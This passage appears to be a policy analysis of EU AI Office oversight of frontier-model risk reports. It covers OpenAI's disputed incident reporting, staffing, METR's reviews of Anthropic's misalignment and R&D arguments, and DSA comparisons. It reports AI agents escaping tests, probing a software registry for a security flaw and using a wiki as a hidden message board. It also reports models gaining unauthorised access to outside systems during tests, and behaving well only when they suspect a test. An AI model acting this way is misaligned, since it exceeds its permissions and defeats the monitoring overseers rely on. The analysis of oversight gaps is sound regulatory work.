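The requests are a preliminary step and do not imply that a company has broken the law. Whether the Act covers models that escape during testing is still disputed. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing.

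The Commission's language became tougher on 11 September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was describing what the law allows and did not announce a recall. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility in connection with specific incidents before.

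### OpenAI's disputed incident reports

If companies file incident reports, the Office can use them to check a Model Report against what happened. OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face, and the disputes concern two other cases.

One is RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw.

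The other case is a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. According to Cornelißen, who cites Reuters, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report on it. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Both accounts are second-hand on this point, and the conflict is unresolved. Regnier would not say when the report he was asked about had arrived. The timing matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay.

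OpenAI may have judged that neither case was a "serious incident", since the Act leaves the threshold somewhat unclear. Even if so, a near miss can also be a reason to update a Model Report under the Code, so the Office could ask OpenAI whether it had considered the two cases and why it had or had not updated its Model Reports.

### Does the Office have enough people?

Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web reported 36 in July. Both safety figures are less than half of the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter called for. The chairs wanted 200 staff to implement the Act as a whole. The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models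 by 2030.

The number of reports alone looks manageable. If ten companies each filed four reports or updates a year, the unit would receive 40, or about one for each member of staff. Even if staff spent only half their time on them, each would get about six months of one person's work.

The difficulty is more about timing and expertise. Rival companies often release models within days of each other, and officials need to find any serious problem in the first weeks. Reviewing a single report also requires specialists in biology, security, manipulation and loss of control. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so they might find a weak virology test harder to spot than a weak hacking test. The same people also handle incidents and requests, and the 2026 amendments gave the Office more AI systems to supervise.

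Hiring is slow as well. In the statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs urged the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches leading researchers directly, pays them well above normal government rates and recruits quickly. They also worried that nobody at the Office was responsible for following developments in frontier AI. Someone in that role would be the natural person to read the part of each Model Report on changes to the wider risk landscape.

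Outside help makes up for some of this. The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, with model testing among his subjects, and the Scientific Panel has 60 members. The consortium led by FAR.AI is developing biological tests under contract. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Earlier in the year, companies gave such access only voluntarily, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. The Commission can now demand access, but it still needs people with the expertise to use it.

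Company employees may be the most useful source. The Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also recommended. An official reading a Model Report may be unable to tell that the company left out a test with an alarming result, but the person who ran the test would know.

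## How far can a report written by the developer be trusted?

The company that writes a Model Report wants to release the model. It chooses most of the tests, runs them, decides which results are relevant and argues that the risk is acceptable. It can mislead readers by stopping its tests at a convenient point or by interpreting an ambiguous result in its own favor, and it may do both in good faith. Outright lying is harder and probably not the main worry, because a false report can later be used as evidence against the company and its employees can alert the AI Office. Recent evidence suggests that test results and a model's visible reasoning can both understate what the model does.

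No Model Report appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check one. The closest substitute is the Risk Report that Anthropic writes under its own safety policy. METR has reviewed parts of several such reports and published its opinion of Anthropic's reasoning.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models together. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend, serves much the same purpose as the loss-of-control part of a Model Report.

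Anthropic argues for eight claims in the section. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also argues that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not found is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers.

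Anthropic rates hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they can fail separately. Suppose each would miss a real problem 30% of the time. If the failures were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3^4). If they all failed for the same reason, such as a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, all four would miss it 30% of the time. Anthropic lists this kind of test awareness among the section's limitations.

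The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided an outside check for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

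Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This argument is closest to the first of the eight claims, and it weakens each time the models become more capable, whereas good monitoring might also protect against the next model.

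Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples, redacted from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In May, METR had reached a similarly mixed judgment on the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from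 outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments in 2026 and accepted the low risk rating each time. The reviews give some reassurance that the models are low-risk, but much less that the reports can be trusted, because METR often relied on evidence the reports did not contain.

### What a regulator could learn from the same material

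When a Model Report arrives, an official will often have the company's full text but little independent evidence, much as METR's October reviewers did. METR's experience suggests that the full text is well worth having, since it changed the reviewers' opinion of a safeguard that was part of the argument.

Another part of the same Risk Report shows how a public version can leave out important doubts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic put the gain in research speed from AI well above zero but short of a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions are consistent, but the private one would be more useful to an official deciding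 how urgently to examine the company's next model.

The AI Office's position differs from METR's in several ways, some of which favour the Office. It can demand further records and test the model, and a company cannot veto its conclusions. METR's October reviewers had to judge from one document that the company had agreed to share.

In other respects METR had the easier job. Its three reviewers examined one type of risk at one company, while the AI Office's small safety unit has to cover every systemic risk in every filing. METR also published its reasoning, so other experts could challenge it, but few people will be able to tell officials if they misjudge a confidential report. Finally, Anthropic had agreed to the outside review and published its report, whereas a company writing for an authority that can fine it may be less forthcoming.

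### Self-written risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU has relied on companies' own risk reports before. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children. The first assessments were due in 2023, and the companies published most of them, without the confidential passages, in November 2024.

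The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaigning organisations, published an initial analysis of the platforms' reports in March 2025. It found that platforms had concentrated on what users might post and paid too little attention to risks from the design of their own services, such as their recommendation algorithms. The reports described many safeguards but gave little data on whether they worked, and little evidence that platforms had properly consulted the people affected. These organisations generally want stricter enforcement, but the reports are public, so readers can check the analysis against them.

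An AI developer could similarly choose to write at length about malicious users and briefly about the model's own tendencies. The Code makes this harder than the DSA does, because it requires developers to cover loss of control and to provide test results with samples.

The DSA also requires each of these platforms to pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation. The auditor gives an opinion on the company's compliance. If it recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will make them or justifies not doing so. Unlike the risk reports, the audits provided an outsider's finding that a company had fallen short on a particular duty, with a deadline for the company to respond.

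The first auditors under the Digital Services Act (DSA) added less on whether the companies' risk assessments were any good. The DSA doesn't set a detailed standard for a good assessment, so the auditors relied partly on benchmarks the companies had supplied. Some also declined to conclude whether companies had met duties that the Commission was already investigating.

The Code has no direct equivalent of these audits. Outside evaluators test the model, but the Code does not specifically require an independent reviewer to judge whether the report's conclusion follows from its evidence. METR has done this for Anthropic by agreement. A compulsory audit would extend that check to other companies, though the auditors would face the same lack of standards.

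The Commission has made more progress when it had evidence to compare with a company's account. In July 2025, it preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. Temu had relied on general industry information, but a mystery-shopping exercise suggested that customers were very likely to find non-compliant goods, such as baby toys and small electronics. The AI Office could challenge a Model Report in the same way by running its own tests on the model.

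A regulator can act more easily on a missing assessment than on a poor one. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. TikTok suspended the programme within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw it permanently. Deadlines for Model Reports could be useful for the same reason, even if the Office is slow to judge their contents.

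### The case for relying on the reports

Only the developer can write a Model Report, because only the developer knows how it trained the model, which safeguards it tried and what its staff saw during testing. Regulators in other industries also depend on evidence from the companies they regulate. Drug companies design and pay for many of the trials that medicines regulators rely on, and the regulators manage this conflict of interest partly by examining the data and the plan for each trial.

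The Code provides some similar protections, including unredacted access, raw samples, outside testing and failure conditions that the company states in advance. The dated report also stays on record, so a company that hides a problem risks being exposed by an incident, a later test or an employee.

Companies are also sometimes frank about their own failures. Anthropic's August report, for example, discloses direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, both of which Mowshowitz highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz considers the report candid, provided that Anthropic did not silently omit the worst, which readers cannot check from the report alone.

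### How well the protections work

Unredacted access can show the AI Office only what the company itself knows. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content, and then retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If the company had described those classifiers to officials during the gap, it would probably have sincerely told them that the protection was in place.

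Raw samples have a similar weakness, and five of them are unlikely to include a rare event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the cases by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth.

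Anthropic found the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious. No random sample of a practical size would have revealed the fourth incident, but preparing transcripts for an outsider led the company to examine some it had not examined before. This is a good reason for the AI Office to request large sets of records, even if its staff can read only a fraction of them.

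Outside evaluators can correct a company's mistakes, but their work before a release is often brief. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish one. METR judged that the model was probably a normal step forward, but this independent judgment relied partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic itself.

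More access helps, although the company still controls what outsiders can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. Brinsa reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for the redacted evidence, but an evaluator's report attached to a Model Report would not automatically include it.

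Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These conditions are sensible, but the company still chooses whom to admit and can presumably end the arrangement. In a progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. The Code's reports mostly assess one model at its release, though the six-monthly updates and the rules on company-wide Frameworks partly provide for periodic, company-wide assessment.

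Failure conditions are less useful when it is hard to measure whether they have occurred. Suppose a company had written that its justification would fail if AI doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa describes METR's attempt to measure something similar, using a score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If the company said that the condition had not occurred, a critic could use the same data to argue that it had.

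Such a disagreement has already occurred over an existing threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The Risk Report also lists changes to Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a threshold is less useful as a warning if the company can change it whenever a model gets close. Under the Code, the changelog in an updated Model Report would at least show the AI Office that a failure condition had changed, and why.

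Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is too early to talk of auditing safety claims because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that someone else could cleanly verify. For the same reasons, the comparison with drug trials does not hold. Cotra is largely right about loss of control. The objection is weaker for simpler claims, such as whether a filter was running or how many people took part in a study, and many of the mistakes described here involved such facts. But companies' tests are not comparable, which makes even the better-understood biological risks harder to judge.

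The record is probably the most useful protection, because it becomes more informative over time. But it can be wrong for months. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without any major incident. Anthropic later discovered that the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents had taken place in January and involved an early version of the same model. The incident happened in a test, not in public use, and knowing about it might not have changed METR's conclusion.

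A recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code warns that companies may lose or overwrite information about the lead-up to an incident before they learn of the incident, and calls for them to keep track of such information beforehand. Anthropic found a January incident in August, which it could not have done without logs from the time. If a discovery like this led a company to update a Model Report, officials could see how long the earlier version had been wrong.
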